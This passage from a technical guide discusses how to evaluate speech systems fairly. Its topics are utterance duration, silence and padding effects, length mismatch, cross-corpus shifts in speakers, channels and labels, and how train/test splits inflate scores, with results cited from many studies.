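The evaluator should also check how many windows of each file the system scores. The detector in *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) averages its output over five evenly spaced four-second windows. If a file is shorter than four seconds, the detector repeats the audio and takes five windows from the repeated version. Averaging reduces random variation, but it also means that the score of a 20-second file draws on 20 seconds of speech, compared with three seconds for a three-second file.

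### Speech time and file time

A five-second file with a second of silence at each end contains three seconds of speech. In *PadAug*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how such silence affects speaker verifiers. They cut VoxCeleb1 test utterances to three seconds, added one second of silence at each end, and then used a voice activity detector (software that finds where speech occurs) to remove silence from the lengthened clips. The table gives equal error rates on VoxCeleb1-O.

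| Verifier | 3 s cut | Same cut with 2 s of silence added | Added silence, then speech detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 1.35% | 1.41% | 1.29% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, 512 channels | 1.47% | 1.78% | 1.43% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, 1,024 channels | 1.18% | 1.47% | 1.22% |
| CAM++ | 1.04% | 1.25% | 1.03% |

The files lengthened with silence gave error rates 5% to 25% higher in relative terms, although they contained the same speech. An evaluator who sorted clips by file length would have counted them as five-second clips and underestimated the benefit of longer speech. The speech detector removed nearly all of the increase in error, as did training on clips with random stretches of silence, the method Huang and colleagues propose. After that training, ResNet34's error was 1.17% with or without the added silence.

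The evaluator should define duration by speech time and report file time alongside it. Measuring speech time requires a silence threshold, and a strict one can also remove speech. Elabid and Arar trimmed the ends of files at three thresholds. The mildest drops frames more than 40 decibels below the loudest one, and it removed a median of 1.17 seconds from genuine files in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. The strictest, 15 decibels, removed medians of 1.64 seconds and 54% of the file. The extra audio it removed begins where the milder threshold had already detected sound, so it may include breaths and weak consonants, and a one-second clip contains little speech to begin with.

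Pauses inside an utterance are harder to deal with because deleting them creates joins in the audio. Choosing stretches of recording with few pauses is usually simpler.

### Whether to shorten the enrolment

A verification trial compares two recordings, and the evaluator can shorten one or both. Jung and colleagues kept the enrolment recording at five seconds and cut the test recording to five, three, two or one second. This design suits telephone banking, but a forensic examiner who compares two brief recordings would want a test that shortens both.

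This choice also changes the baseline. The previous section compared full-length trials with trials that used five seconds of enrolment and a one-second test clip, so both sides got shorter. Jung and colleagues' averages can be used to estimate how much the shorter enrolment contributed. For the ResNet34 baseline on VoxCeleb1-O, the EER was 4.33% with one-second test clips and averaged 2.24% over the four test lengths, so the other three lengths average about 1.54%. The five-second test was presumably the easiest of them, so its EER was probably no higher than 1.54%, against 1.02% for full recordings. Cutting both sides to five seconds therefore probably accounts for at most about half a point of the 3.3-point loss, and shortening the test clip further accounts for the rest.

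Papers don't always make the enrolment length clear. For ECAPA-TDNN with one-second clips, Zhao and colleagues report an EER of 12.82% and Jung and colleagues 4.84%, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. Zhao and colleagues probably used one-second clips for both enrolment and test, because they cut "each test utterance" and VoxCeleb1 trials pair two such utterances. They also trained on a smaller corpus.

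### Padding and normalisation

Many networks need inputs of a fixed size, and even flexible ones usually process recordings in batches where every recording has the same length, so software lengthens short clips. It may add zeros (digital silence), repeat the clip until it fills the window, or reflect it (play it forwards, then backwards). Processing each clip separately at its original length avoids this but is slower.

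Zeros seem harmless because they contain no sound. But in WavLM Base, a common self-supervised encoder, they change the features of the speech next to them. Elabid and Arar explain why:

1. The encoder's first layer turns the waveform into 512 channels, each a sequence of numbers over time.
2. A normalisation step subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It computes both over the whole input, padded zeros included.
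3. The zeros shift the mean and the standard deviation, so the normalised values for the real speech change as well.
4. The later transformer layers receive these changed values. Software can give those layers an attention mask, which makes them ignore padded positions, but the mask has no effect on the normalisation that came before.

If a channel has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 over four time steps of speech, its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding four zeros lowers the mean to 2.5 and raises the standard deviation to 2.96, so the same speech values become −0.17, 0.51, 1.18 and 1.86. The network then receives different numbers for the same speech.

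To measure the effect of padding, Elabid and Arar took 500 random training files from ASVspoof 2019 and extracted features from each at its native length, padded with zeros to four seconds, and padded the same way with a mask. They divided the average change in the features by the average size of the unpadded features. At layer 4 of the encoder, this ratio was 0.31 for the original files and 0.44 for files with leading and trailing silence removed. The trimmed files needed more padding, a median of 1.76 seconds against 0.85. The mask reduced the ratios to 0.15 and 0.34.

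The change also grows with the amount of padding. On the trimmed files, without a mask, it was about 0.20 for less than one second of zeros and about 0.94 for more than three seconds. This particularly affects short-utterance tests, since a one-second clip in a four-second window has three seconds of zeros, and its features may change by nearly as much as their own size. When software pads each clip to the longest one in its batch, the features can also depend on the other clips in that batch.

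Padding had much less effect on the error rates. Elabid and Arar compared padded and native-length features for two detectors, each time training and testing on the same kind of features:

| Detector and test set | Native length | Zero padding |
|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed audio, ASVspoof 2019 | 1.48% | 1.23% |
| Untrimmed audio, In-the-Wild | 18.26% | 18.92% |
| Trimmed audio, ASVspoof 2019 | 6.44% | 6.42% |
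| Trimmed audio, In-the-Wild | 15.12% | 14.00% |

Padding helped on some test sets and hurt on another. A classifier given only the amount of padding did little better than chance, so padding wasn't much of a shortcut. But these detectors had seen padded clips in training, and most of those clips needed only moderate padding. The results therefore don't show how a detector trained on long clips would handle one-second clips padded heavily with zeros. They also cover only WavLM Base, and encoders with different normalisation may behave differently. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, found that a detector based on XLS-R, another encoder, was most sensitive to changes in the non-speech parts of its input. According to Elabid and Arar, those experiments also manipulated zero padding.

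Other comparisons found larger effects on error. In *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026), a convolutional detector had an average EER of 8.05% over three test sets with zero padding and 3.16% with symmetric padding, which mirrors the features at the edge. On one of the sets, FoR, the EER fell from 8.68% to 0.56%. According to the paper, mirroring helps because it avoids an abrupt break at the boundary. The drop is large, but the results come from a single network design.

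Rimon, Gal and Permuter (2026), in *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech*, used reflection to classify short segments within partly faked recordings. They trained versions with inputs of one, two and four seconds. With one XLS-R encoder and no other augmentation, the EERs on the evaluation set were 5.07%, 4.08% and 3.94%, respectively. But most of the segments were shorter than one second, so for those the longer inputs added only more reflections of the same speech. They suggest that the encoder works better on inputs closer in length to its pretraining data, or that repeated exposure to the same evidence makes its output more stable. Some of the gain could also come from the minority of segments longer than a second, which would lose speech in a one-second input.

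If the short clips in a test are full of repeats, a curve of error against "input length" mixes the benefit of more speech with the benefit of a fuller window. Zhao and colleagues looped clips to 15 seconds, which is one way to separate the two.

For a duration test, I would use each clip at its native length if the system accepts it, because the features then depend only on the clip. If the network needs a fixed-size input, I would repeat the clip to avoid long stretches of artificial silence. If a product pads with zeros, its developer should test that too, because customers will use the product with that padding.

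A test should pad short files the same way in every condition. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) compared four-second inputs with full-length ones, and in both conditions it repeated the audio of shorter files to reach four seconds. The two conditions therefore differed only for files longer than four seconds.

### How silence handling changes an apparent duration effect

Elabid and Arar's results on In-the-Wild, the corpus of real and fake recordings of public figures, show how preprocessing can interact with length. Their system used at most the central four seconds of each file, without padding. They split the corpus into 19,387 files of up to four seconds and 12,392 longer ones, and tested detectors with and without silence trimming in training and in testing.

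| Training audio | Test audio | EER, up to 4 s | EER, over 4 s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 20.34% | 16.65% | 3.7 points |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 19.44% | 16.57% | 2.9 points |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 19.65% | 12.81% | 6.8 points |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 17.43% | 12.70% | 4.7 points |

Short files were harder in every case, but the gap in error between short and long files ranged from 2.9 to 6.8 points depending only on how the silence was handled. Trimming the test audio has almost no effect on long files, because it mostly shifts the four-second window along the recording, but in a short file it removes part of the input. For the detector trained on trimmed audio, trimming the test audio lowered the error by 2.2 points on short files and 0.1 points on long files.

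None of the four differences measures only duration, because the short and long files are different recordings. In-the-Wild also has only 54 speakers in each class, so the overall error rates are uncertain by about five points either way. The effect of trimming on the short files is more certain because it comes from comparing the same files before and after trimming.

### Comparing training and test lengths

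A system may do badly on short clips because its training included few of them, so an evaluator should compare the distributions of clip lengths in the training and test data. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *ReDimNet2+* for part of VoxBlink2, a corpus of YouTube speech that they used to train and test a speaker-recognition system.

| Share of files shorter than | Training | Evaluation |
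|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 11.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 s | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 s | 45.1% | 30.9% |
| 10 s | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| 20 s | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| 30 s | 97.4% | 97.1% |

Files under three seconds make up 22.7% of the training set but only 9.7% of the evaluation set. An average over this evaluation set would therefore mostly reflect performance on longer clips, even though the system trained on many short ones.

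In training, the network receives windows cut from the files, never whole files. Borodin and colleagues first used random windows of about two seconds, then three, then six, and repeated any file that was too short. With a two-second window, about 11% of these training files need repeating, and every longer file becomes a two-second example. With a six-second window, at least 45% need repeating. An evaluator should therefore tabulate window lengths and the share of repeated files as well as file lengths.

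The original ReDimNet2 has a published EER of 0.29% on full VoxCeleb1-O utterances. Borodin and colleagues got 1.60% when they ran the public version on random four-second windows. They note that having less speech per clip could explain part of the difference, but they did not isolate its effect. Their own version of the network, which had more training on more corpora, reached 0.35% on four-second windows. Four seconds of speech are evidently enough for that score, so most of the 1.60% must have some other cause, such as the way the public version was trained.

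Retraining at each test length removes much of the mismatch. In *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026) repeated the second of two training stages for each window length, using a system that judges whether two clips came from the same speech generator. The EER rose from 14.5% at four seconds to 18.3% at two, 22.3% at one and 24.9% at half a second. Such results show how well a system could do at each length if retrained, and measuring how well it will do unchanged requires testing one fixed system.

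### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a speaker verifier that trained on four-second clips and accepts input of any length. The steps are:

1. Run one speech detector over all recordings and keep those with at least eight seconds of nearly continuous speech.
2. Pick a random point in each such stretch, and cut clips of 8, 4, 2 and 1 seconds around it, so that each contains the shorter ones.
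3. Take enrolment speech from a different recording of the same person, always eight seconds long and never padded.
4. Collect natural utterances with 0.8 to 1.2 seconds of speech, ideally short replies by the same people in the same sessions.
5. Score every test clip at native length, and again with zeros up to four seconds.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test clips | Native length | Zeros up to 4 s |
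|---|---|---|
| 8 s cut | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 s cut | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 s cut | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 s cut | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Natural, about 1 s | 7.0% | 11.8% |

At native length, cutting utterances from eight seconds to one makes performance 3.4 points worse. Some of that difference may come from the mismatch with the four-second training clips rather than from lost information. To separate the two, the evaluator would train another version with one-second crops included and measure how much of the difference disappears.

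Padding worsens the result by another 4.5 points at one second, and the developer may be able to avoid that by changing a few lines of code. Results are 2.4 points worse on the natural clips than on the one-second cuts, which suggests that short replies are harder for reasons other than their length. If the natural clips came from another corpus, the 2.4-point gap would also reflect differences in microphones, rooms and speakers.

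If the two columns matched instead, padding would not be a problem for this system. If padding with zeros gave the lower error, the verifier was probably trained on padded clips rather than short unpadded ones. If the error were lower on natural clips than on cut ones, the cuts may be damaging words at the edges, and the evaluator could repeat the test with cuts between words.

Error that is lowest at four seconds and higher at eight is a sign of length mismatch, because the eight-second clip contains all the speech in the four-second one. If the scores at four and eight seconds are identical for every trial, the software is probably cropping long clips to the middle four seconds, in which case the test has no real eight-second condition.

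## What changes when recordings come from another corpus

Careful cutting can shorten clips while changing little else, but moving to another corpus changes many things at once: the speakers and their accents, the microphone and transmission channel, the room, whether people read aloud or talk freely, the words they use, sometimes the language, and the annotators' rules for transcripts and labels. To measure how much one of these matters, researchers need comparisons that keep most of the others the same.

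Together, the differences between corpora can raise error sharply. Dey, Saha and Sahidullah (2021), in *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition*, trained a language identifier on each of three Indian corpora and tested each identifier on all three, using five languages that the corpora share. The identifier trained on IIITH-ILSC had an average EER of 11.8% on new speakers from that corpus and 43.3% on the LDC South Asian corpus, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Lengthening the clips from three seconds to nine reduced the error on the LDC recordings only from 43.4% to 43.2%. The LDC corpus contains telephone conversations in local dialects. The third corpus, IITKGP-MLILSC, contains studio recordings of broadcast news in the standard languages, and IIITH-ILSC mixes both kinds of speech. Any of these differences could explain the higher error on the LDC corpus.

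### Voices and sentences already in the training data

Part of a cross-corpus gap can come from an inflated in-domain score. In *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Agarwal and Zesch (2020) trained Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser on German corpora. One of them, TUDA-De, has 184 hours of audio but only seven hours of distinct material, because five microphones recorded each sample and many people read the same sentences. A random split therefore puts the same sentences in both the training and test sets. The table gives error rates for recognisers trained on TUDA-De.

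| Test recordings | WER |
|---|---|
| TUDA-De, random split | 14.9% |
| TUDA-De, no speakers shared with training | 37.2% |
| TUDA-De, no sentences shared with training | 66.9% |
| TUDA-De, neither shared | 74.1% |
| Common Voice (sentences read by volunteers) | 79.3% |
| M-AILABS (mostly audiobooks) | 79.7% |

Error is about 65 points higher on the outside corpora than on the random split. When the in-domain test uses new speakers and new sentences, its error is within six points of the error on the outside corpora. Most of the increase that seemed to come from changing corpus was therefore due to unfamiliar sentences and voices, an effect the random split had hidden.

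Recognisers that start from large pretrained models depend much less on having the test speakers in their training data. In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) present a corpus in which speakers of 19 African languages describe pictures in their own words, and they fine-tuned three pretrained models on it. For 13 of the languages, they compared a random split with a speaker-disjoint one. Average WER was about 40% to 46% with the random split and rose by only 2.0 to 3.2 points when the shared speakers were removed.

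### Speakers and accents

New speakers have different pitch, vocal tracts and pronunciation. In the German study, a recogniser trained only on men had a WER of 63.5% on men and 87.4% on women who read the same sentences. One trained only on women had a WER of 55.2% on women and 88.3% on men.

Accent matters especially for language identification, because an accent carries the sounds of one language into another. Many Indian speakers of English, for example, pronounce "th" as a dental "d". Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, tested an ECAPA-TDNN identifier trained on YouTube speech in 107 languages. On English with mainstream accents (British, American and Canadian), its accuracy was 87.6% on Common Voice and 73% on EdAcc, a corpus of conversations. On English influenced by another language, its accuracy was about 56% to 57% on both corpora. The errors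 followed the speakers' backgrounds. When the identifier got Dutch-accented English wrong, for example, it labeled it Dutch 82.6% of the time.

These corpora differ in more than accent, but everyone in the Speech Accent Archive reads the same English text. Vocabulary therefore can't explain why the identifier recognised the language in 99% of the American recordings and 72% of the others.

Bafna and Wiesner suspected that the identifier relied on brief stretches of sound and largely ignored how sounds combine into words. To test this, they cut recordings into half-second pieces and reversed their order, which destroys most words and all sentences. On accented English, the identifier's performance fell by only 1.9% in relative terms, while a model that had first learned to predict where in the world a recording came from lost 15.8%. The second model was also more accurate on accented English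 in EdAcc, at 76% against 65%.

That comparison involves only a few models, which differ in other ways too. A second experiment is more convincing because Bafna and Wiesner changed the identifier itself, adding a component that reads the sequence of phonemes in the recording. Accuracy on non-native English in Common Voice, averaged over speakers, rose from 34.5% to 68.9%.

The problem persists in newer systems. Fernandes and Choudhary trained the language identifier Anuvani-LID on 54,643 hours of Indian speech, including 13,039 hours of Indian English, mostly lectures. It still labelled 40% of the utterances in Svarah, a corpus of Indian-accented English, as one of India's other languages.

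### Microphone, line and room

A microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, a telephone line removes frequencies above about 4 kHz, and a room adds echoes. The network receives the voice with all of these changes.

Some of the difference between corpora is easy to undo. If a microphone alters the sound in the same way throughout a recording, subtracting each acoustic feature's average over the recording removes most of the effect. When Dey and colleagues did this, the three-second EER of the identifier trained on IIITH-ILSC fell from 46.3% to 30.3% on the studio news, but only from 43.4% to 43.1% on the telephone conversations. They attribute the smaller improvement to a larger acoustic mismatch with the telephone corpus. Its dialects and conversational style may matter as much, and subtracting an average doesn't remove those.

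Porjazovski, Moisio and Kurimo (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation in spoken language understanding*, trained a WavLM-based classifier only on headset recordings of spoken commands. They tested it on one set of speakers, recorded with and without a headset. For each command, the classifier had to predict the intent, a combination of a general scenario ("play") and an action ("podcast"). Its score (micro F1, which here equals accuracy) fell from 79.7% with a headset to 42.1% without one. Predicting only the scenario was easier, and that score fell from 85.4% to 69.9%. Removing the headset changes the microphone and its distance from the mouth, which lets it pick up more of the room's sound, so the experiment measures these effects together.

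Simulation can separate the effects of telephone lines, echo, and noise. Fernandes and Choudhary ran the same clips from FLEURS, a corpus of read Wikipedia sentences, through a simulated telephone line, simulated echo, and noise as loud as the speech. The table gives macro-F1 over ten languages.

| Version of the same clips | Anuvani-LID | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.961 | 0.977 | 0.773 |
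| Telephone line | 0.913 | 0.970 | 0.758 |
| Echo | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.702 |
| Noise | 0.951 | 0.966 | 0.721 |

The simulated telephone line hurts Anuvani-LID most, although about 30% of its training examples went through the same simulation. Echo hurts Azure most, and none of the conditions tested here affects Gemini much. A corpus with poor microphones may therefore be hard for one system and easy for another. The telephone simulation doesn't capture how people speak differently on the phone, such as in fragments.

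Clinical screening seems more fragile. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using the output of nine self-supervised encoders and one set of hand-designed acoustic features. They started with an in-domain test and then introduced increasingly large changes. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of patients and the share of healthy people classified correctly.

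| Test recordings | Average change from the in-domain test |
|---|---|
| A second take by the same people in the same session | −1.9 points |
| Other speakers of the same language, under different recording conditions | −12.5 points |
| Another corpus, in another language | −16.3 points |

The classifiers lost little accuracy on second takes, so they did not depend much on chance details of one recording. The second row comes from two groups of Spanish speakers who did the same speaking tasks, one in clean and one in noisier conditions. Classifiers trained on clean speech lost 16 to 19 points on noisy speech, depending on the task, while those trained on noisy speech lost 7 to 8 points on clean speech. The hand-designed features, which include loudness and small irregularities of the voice, lost 32 points on average. These averages are rough because the noisy group has only 40 people and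 the results varied widely between encoders.

### Words and speaking style

Porjazovski and colleagues also measured the effect of new content within the same corpus. They trained two versions of the scenario classifier on equally large training sets and tested both on the same commands. Half of one training set consisted of commands with the same intents as the test commands. The other contained none of them, so the classifier might learn the "play" scenario from "launch super mario" and then have to recognise it in a request for the next podcast episode. The score fell from 85.6% to 52.7%, a loss of 33 points, which is about twice what the same kind of classifier lost without the headset. The words with the most influence on the predictions were often "a" and "the", so the researchers hypothesise that the classifier partly relied on sentence patterns.

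Switching between read and spontaneous speech appears to raise error rates less, at least for pretrained recognisers. Diack and colleagues compared two versions of MMS, Meta's multilingual recogniser, in six African languages. On the spontaneous picture descriptions in WAXAL, the version trained on WAXAL had an average WER of 34%, against 42% for the one trained on FLEURS. On the read sentences in FLEURS, the FLEURS version had 37% and the WAXAL version 42%. On each corpus, the version trained on the other corpus was therefore about five to eight points worse. The speakers and equipment also differed between the corpora, so even this modest gap is not due to speaking style alone. In Lingala, however, the version trained on read speech did better on the spontaneous recordings, with 29% against 33%.

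### Language

A change of language nearly always comes with a change of corpus, so its effect is hard to isolate. In the Parkinson's study, the third row of the table includes both changes. Encoders pretrained on many languages had no consistent advantage there over those pretrained on English alone, though one would expect an advantage if language were the main obstacle.

Emotion recognition allows a better comparison, because some of its corpora share a language and others don't. In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the output of eight pretrained models and tested them on five corpora of acted emotion. The table shows accuracy for four of the models after training on CREMA-D, an English corpus. The classifiers had to choose among the five emotions common to all the corpora.

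| Test corpus | TRILLsson | MMS | WavLM | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, English (in-domain) | 79.7% | 76.5% | 71.4% | 71.1% |
| RAVDESS, English | 72.4% | 38.5% | 32.3% | 64.6% |
| Emo-DB, German | 79.3% | 60.0% | 49.3% | 62.1% |
| AESDD, Greek | 67.9% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 44.6% |
| MESD, Mexican Spanish | 51.7% | 32.6% | 30.6% | 42.4% |

Three of the four models did better on the German corpus than on the other English one. A shared language evidently helps less than some other similarity, perhaps in acting style or recording method. The Spanish corpus is the hardest for all four, but its clips are also short because the speakers say single words. TRILLsson, which its developers trained to capture properties of speech other than the words, transfers best.

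### Labels and transcripts

Two corpora can label the same kind of speech differently. The Indian census category "Hindi" covers 56 mother tongues, and until 2001 it included Maithili, which now counts as a separate language. A language identifier has to reproduce this administrative boundary, and Anuvani-LID labels 4.7% of Hindi test clips as Maithili.

Fernandes and Choudhary tested Anuvani-LID twice on the same recordings, changing only the set of allowed labels. The recordings came from HiACC, a corpus of Hinglish (speech that mixes Hindi and English) whose official label is Hindi. When the model could choose among all 23 of its classes, it labeled 28% of the clips Urdu and 23% English, and its macro-F1 was 0.551. When they restricted it to ten languages, excluding English, its macro-F1 rose to 0.729. English can be a reasonable label for a clip full of English words.

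For recognisers, the equivalent problem is transcription. Amharic writers may separate words with a space or with a traditional mark of two dots. If scoring software deletes that mark as punctuation, neighbouring words are joined and the WER rises sharply, so Diack and colleagues replaced the mark with a space before counting errors.

Results for clinical labels also depend on who is in the comparison group. Kopar and colleagues applied their Parkinson's classifiers to a German cohort that also included people with dementia. Only 9 of 540 combinations of encoder, task and training corpus separated Parkinson's patients from healthy people at least moderately well. In all nine, the classifier gave people with dementia similarly high scores. Testing only against healthy volunteers would have missed this problem, which matters because clinics see patients with both conditions.

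#### Dementia markers that change direction

Corpora for dementia screening differ in task, language and diagnosis at once. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, used four corpora, three in Mandarin and one in English. In some, people describe a picture, and in another they also do fluency tests and converse. The researchers tested on each corpus in turn after training on the other three.

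A model given only transcripts had an AUC of 0.968 on one Mandarin corpus and 0.520, close to chance, on another. Microphones and rooms could affect it only through transcript errors, so the failure must come mostly from what people said, how the transcripts were made, or who counted as impaired. But Lu and colleagues give no in-corpus score for comparison, so the second corpus may be hard for any model.

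They also examined 70 interpretable markers and found that 59 changed direction between corpora. The share of silence, for example, was lower in the impaired group in one corpus and higher in the other three. The count of 59 is not strong evidence that the markers depend on the corpus, because weak markers could produce it too. A marker unrelated to dementia would be higher or lower in the impaired group at random in each of the four corpora. The chance of all four directions matching is 2/16, so about 61 of 70 such markers would change direction. Pronouns made up a larger share of the impaired group's words in all four corpora, and pronoun share was the only marker that the researchers' selection procedure chose every time.

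### Tests that only look cross-corpus

Most of Anuvani-LID's results, which look like great progress after the large losses of 2021, come from tests that are in-domain by the definition used here. At least 87 of its 102 test conditions use unseen clips or speakers from corpora that also supplied training data. Its macro-F1 is 0.961 on FLEURS and 0.953 on SPRING-INX, another Indian corpus. Fernandes and Choudhary describe both as cross-corpus tests, but the breakdown of their benchmark shows that the training data included the training parts of both corpora. Only a group of six conditions includes corpora absent from training, and the scores there vary much more, from 0.98 on studio speech to 0.55 on Hinglish.

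There is still some evidence that the identifier doesn't depend on recognising the corpus. A simple classifier could identify a clip's corpus from the network's upper layers, with a score of 0.90. Fernandes and Choudhary then removed the directions in the network's output that carried this information, and language identification changed by only 0.1 points. The method removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so a more complicated dependence could remain.

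In the WAXAL study, fine-tuning MMS on WAXAL raised its average WER on FLEURS from 36.5% to 42.4%. Meta had trained the released model on FLEURS, so the first figure was an in-domain score, and the increase does not necessarily show poor transfer.

### When training on one corpus helps on others

Fine-tuning on WAXAL usually lowered WER on corpora that were new to the models. Whisper large-v3's average WER fell from 104.7% to 59.0% on FLEURS and from 128.1% to 68.2% on Common Voice. These gains are large partly because Whisper could barely transcribe the languages before fine-tuning. MMS also improved on the two Common Voice languages that allow a before-and-after comparison, for example from 53.5% to 48.5% on Amharic.

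A model can improve on an outside corpus without closing the performance gap between corpora. The table shows results for one model, Google's Gemma 3n 2B, in one language, Luganda.

| Test corpus | WER before fine-tuning on WAXAL | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| WAXAL (in-domain) | 90.0% | 26.6% |
| SALT | 93.1% | 29.9% |
| Common Voice | 118.9% | 57.3% |
| FLEURS | 88.1% | 64.3% |

The model improved on every corpus. Afterwards it was nearly as good on SALT, a corpus of East African languages, as on new speakers from WAXAL, but it still made more than twice as many errors on the two corpora of read sentences. Comparing the two columns can help a developer decide whether to collect such data, and the last two rows are the relevant ones for using the model on read speech.

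### Whether in-domain accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

If the best model in-domain were also the best elsewhere, developers could choose between models without outside corpora. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, examined this for 40 models of different sizes and five architectures, all trained on Google Speech Commands, a corpus of one-second commands such as "yes" and the digits. Models that were more accurate on the clean test set were generally also more accurate on noisy versions of it. A linear fit explained 71% of the variation for models trained on clean speech and over 87% for models trained with added noise.

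The relationship was weaker on outside corpora. Baranger and Maison suggest this is because those tests covered only 10 or 12 of the 35 commands. Another likely reason is that nearly all the models did very well on one of the corpora, and models with almost equal scores are hard to rank.

Training with noise shows how the in-domain score can mislead. Using ordinary spectrograms as input, the researchers added recordings of vehicles, explosions and gunshots to the training data. The best error rates changed as follows:

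| Input and training | Speech Commands, clean | Speech Commands, noisy | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms, clean training | 2.7% | 13.2% | 2.8% |
| Spectrograms, noisy training | 2.1% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| HuBERT features, noisy training | 1.5% | 5.3% | 2.0% |

Noisy training improved both in-domain results but nearly doubled the error on Common Voice. Baranger and Maison describe this as worse performance on unseen speakers, but the speakers in the Speech Commands test set were also absent from training. Something else about Common Voice must be involved, such as its microphones or the way its volunteers speak. Replacing the spectrograms with the output of the HuBERT encoder removed this increase in error.

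In-domain accuracy is an even worse guide for choosing between training corpora. Of the three German recognisers, the one trained on Common Voice had the highest in-domain error, 26.8%, and the lowest errors on other corpora, 43.7% and 54.6%. Common Voice has thousands of speakers, which makes its own test set harder and probably makes it better training material.

Differences between pretrained models can reverse as well. In the emotion results, MMS beat Whisper by five points on CREMA-D but trailed it by 26 points on RAVDESS. Choices within a single model, such as which layer to use, may not carry over either. Kopar and colleagues found that the best in-domain layer of WavLM Large on a syllable-repetition task was layer 24 for the German corpus, layer 1 for the Spanish and layer 22 for the Czech.

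A change that improves accuracy on accented speech can lower it on another corpus. The phoneme component that doubled Bafna and Wiesner's accuracy on non-native English lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 86.6% on FLEURS, which mostly tests native speakers, so a developer who tested only on FLEURS would have rejected it.

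## Splitting the data so that corpus identity cannot give the answer

A system's training data may share speakers, sentences, or microphone noise with its test recordings. How the evaluator splits the data determines this overlap, and therefore what a good score means. The table lists six splits, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Test recordings | What a good score supports | What the system may still exploit |
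|---|---|---|
| Random files | It works on more recordings of the same people | Voices, sentences, sessions, everything about the corpus |
| Unseen speakers | It works on new people recorded in the same way | Sentences, equipment, recruitment |
| Unseen speakers and sentences | It also works on new wording | Equipment, recruitment |
| A later recording period | It keeps working at the same site for a while | The site's recruitment and any equipment it kept |
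| A corpus left out of training | It works on a collection that somebody else made | Overlap with pretraining data, choices developers made after seeing that corpus |
| A corpus collected afresh | It works on people like those recruited | Flaws in the new recruitment |

The order depends on the task. A familiar sentence helps a recogniser more than a familiar voice does, but in clinical screening a system can infer the diagnosis from a familiar voice.

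### Files and speakers

Random splits are still common. SPRING-INX, one of the Indian corpora in Anuvani-LID's benchmark, comes with a split that assigns utterances individually to training or evaluation. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished talking, reports that 511 of the 545 recordings in one SPRING-INX release have utterances in both parts.

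In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much having the same speakers in the training and test data can inflate a screening score. They used DAIC-WOZ, a set of clinical interviews with 189 people, and kept 714 segments from 38 of them as a test set. They built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One contained only segments from the other 151 people. In the other, they replaced 714 of those segments with different segments from the 38 test speakers, so the two sets differed in only 14% of their content.

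| System | Accuracy, no shared speakers | Accuracy, shared speakers | Test speakers identified after shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Same, trained to ignore the speaker | 62.4% | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| XLS-R (frozen) with hand-designed features | 57.3% | 62.3% | 8.3% |

Each person gave one interview and has one label, so if the same speakers appear in the training and test data, a system that recognises a voice can give the right label without detecting depression. The system that could hardly tell the speakers apart gained only five points from this overlap. A network trained to ignore the speaker still identified two-thirds of the 38 voices, compared with 2.6% by guessing. About 70% of the participants are not depressed, so if the test group has a similar mix, a system that always answered "not depressed" would score higher than all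 three systems did without shared speakers.

A patient's label never changes in these data, so a system tested on patients it was trained on can score well by repeating the old diagnosis. It would then fail when a patient recovers, which is when a clinic most needs a new answer. Clinics do see the same patients repeatedly, but that doesn't justify the overlap.

In acted emotion corpora, every actor performs every emotion, so knowing who is speaking doesn't give the label. A model can still memorise how a particular actor sounds when angry. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven published model configurations on three such corpora, with and without speakers shared between the training and test data. All 21 combinations did worse on new speakers, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. A frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder with a small classifier lost the least, falling from 96.8%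 to 89.9% on the German corpus EMO-DB. The largest drop was from 88.1% to 25.0%, for a convolutional network on SAVEE.

Shared voices explain only part of that 63-point loss. SAVEE has four speakers, so holding one out leaves three to train on. Baah-Mensah and Owusu also followed the original papers in making pitch-shifted and stretched copies of the clips before splitting them, so the random test sets contained near-duplicates of training clips. Still, one network lost 31 points on EARS, which has 107 speakers, so the losses aren't limited to small corpora.

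A speaker-disjoint split also requires knowing who is speaking. *TamilEOT* divides its own telephone data by call, but about half of the clips come from call-centre agents, and the same agents probably appear in both training and test calls.

### Sentences

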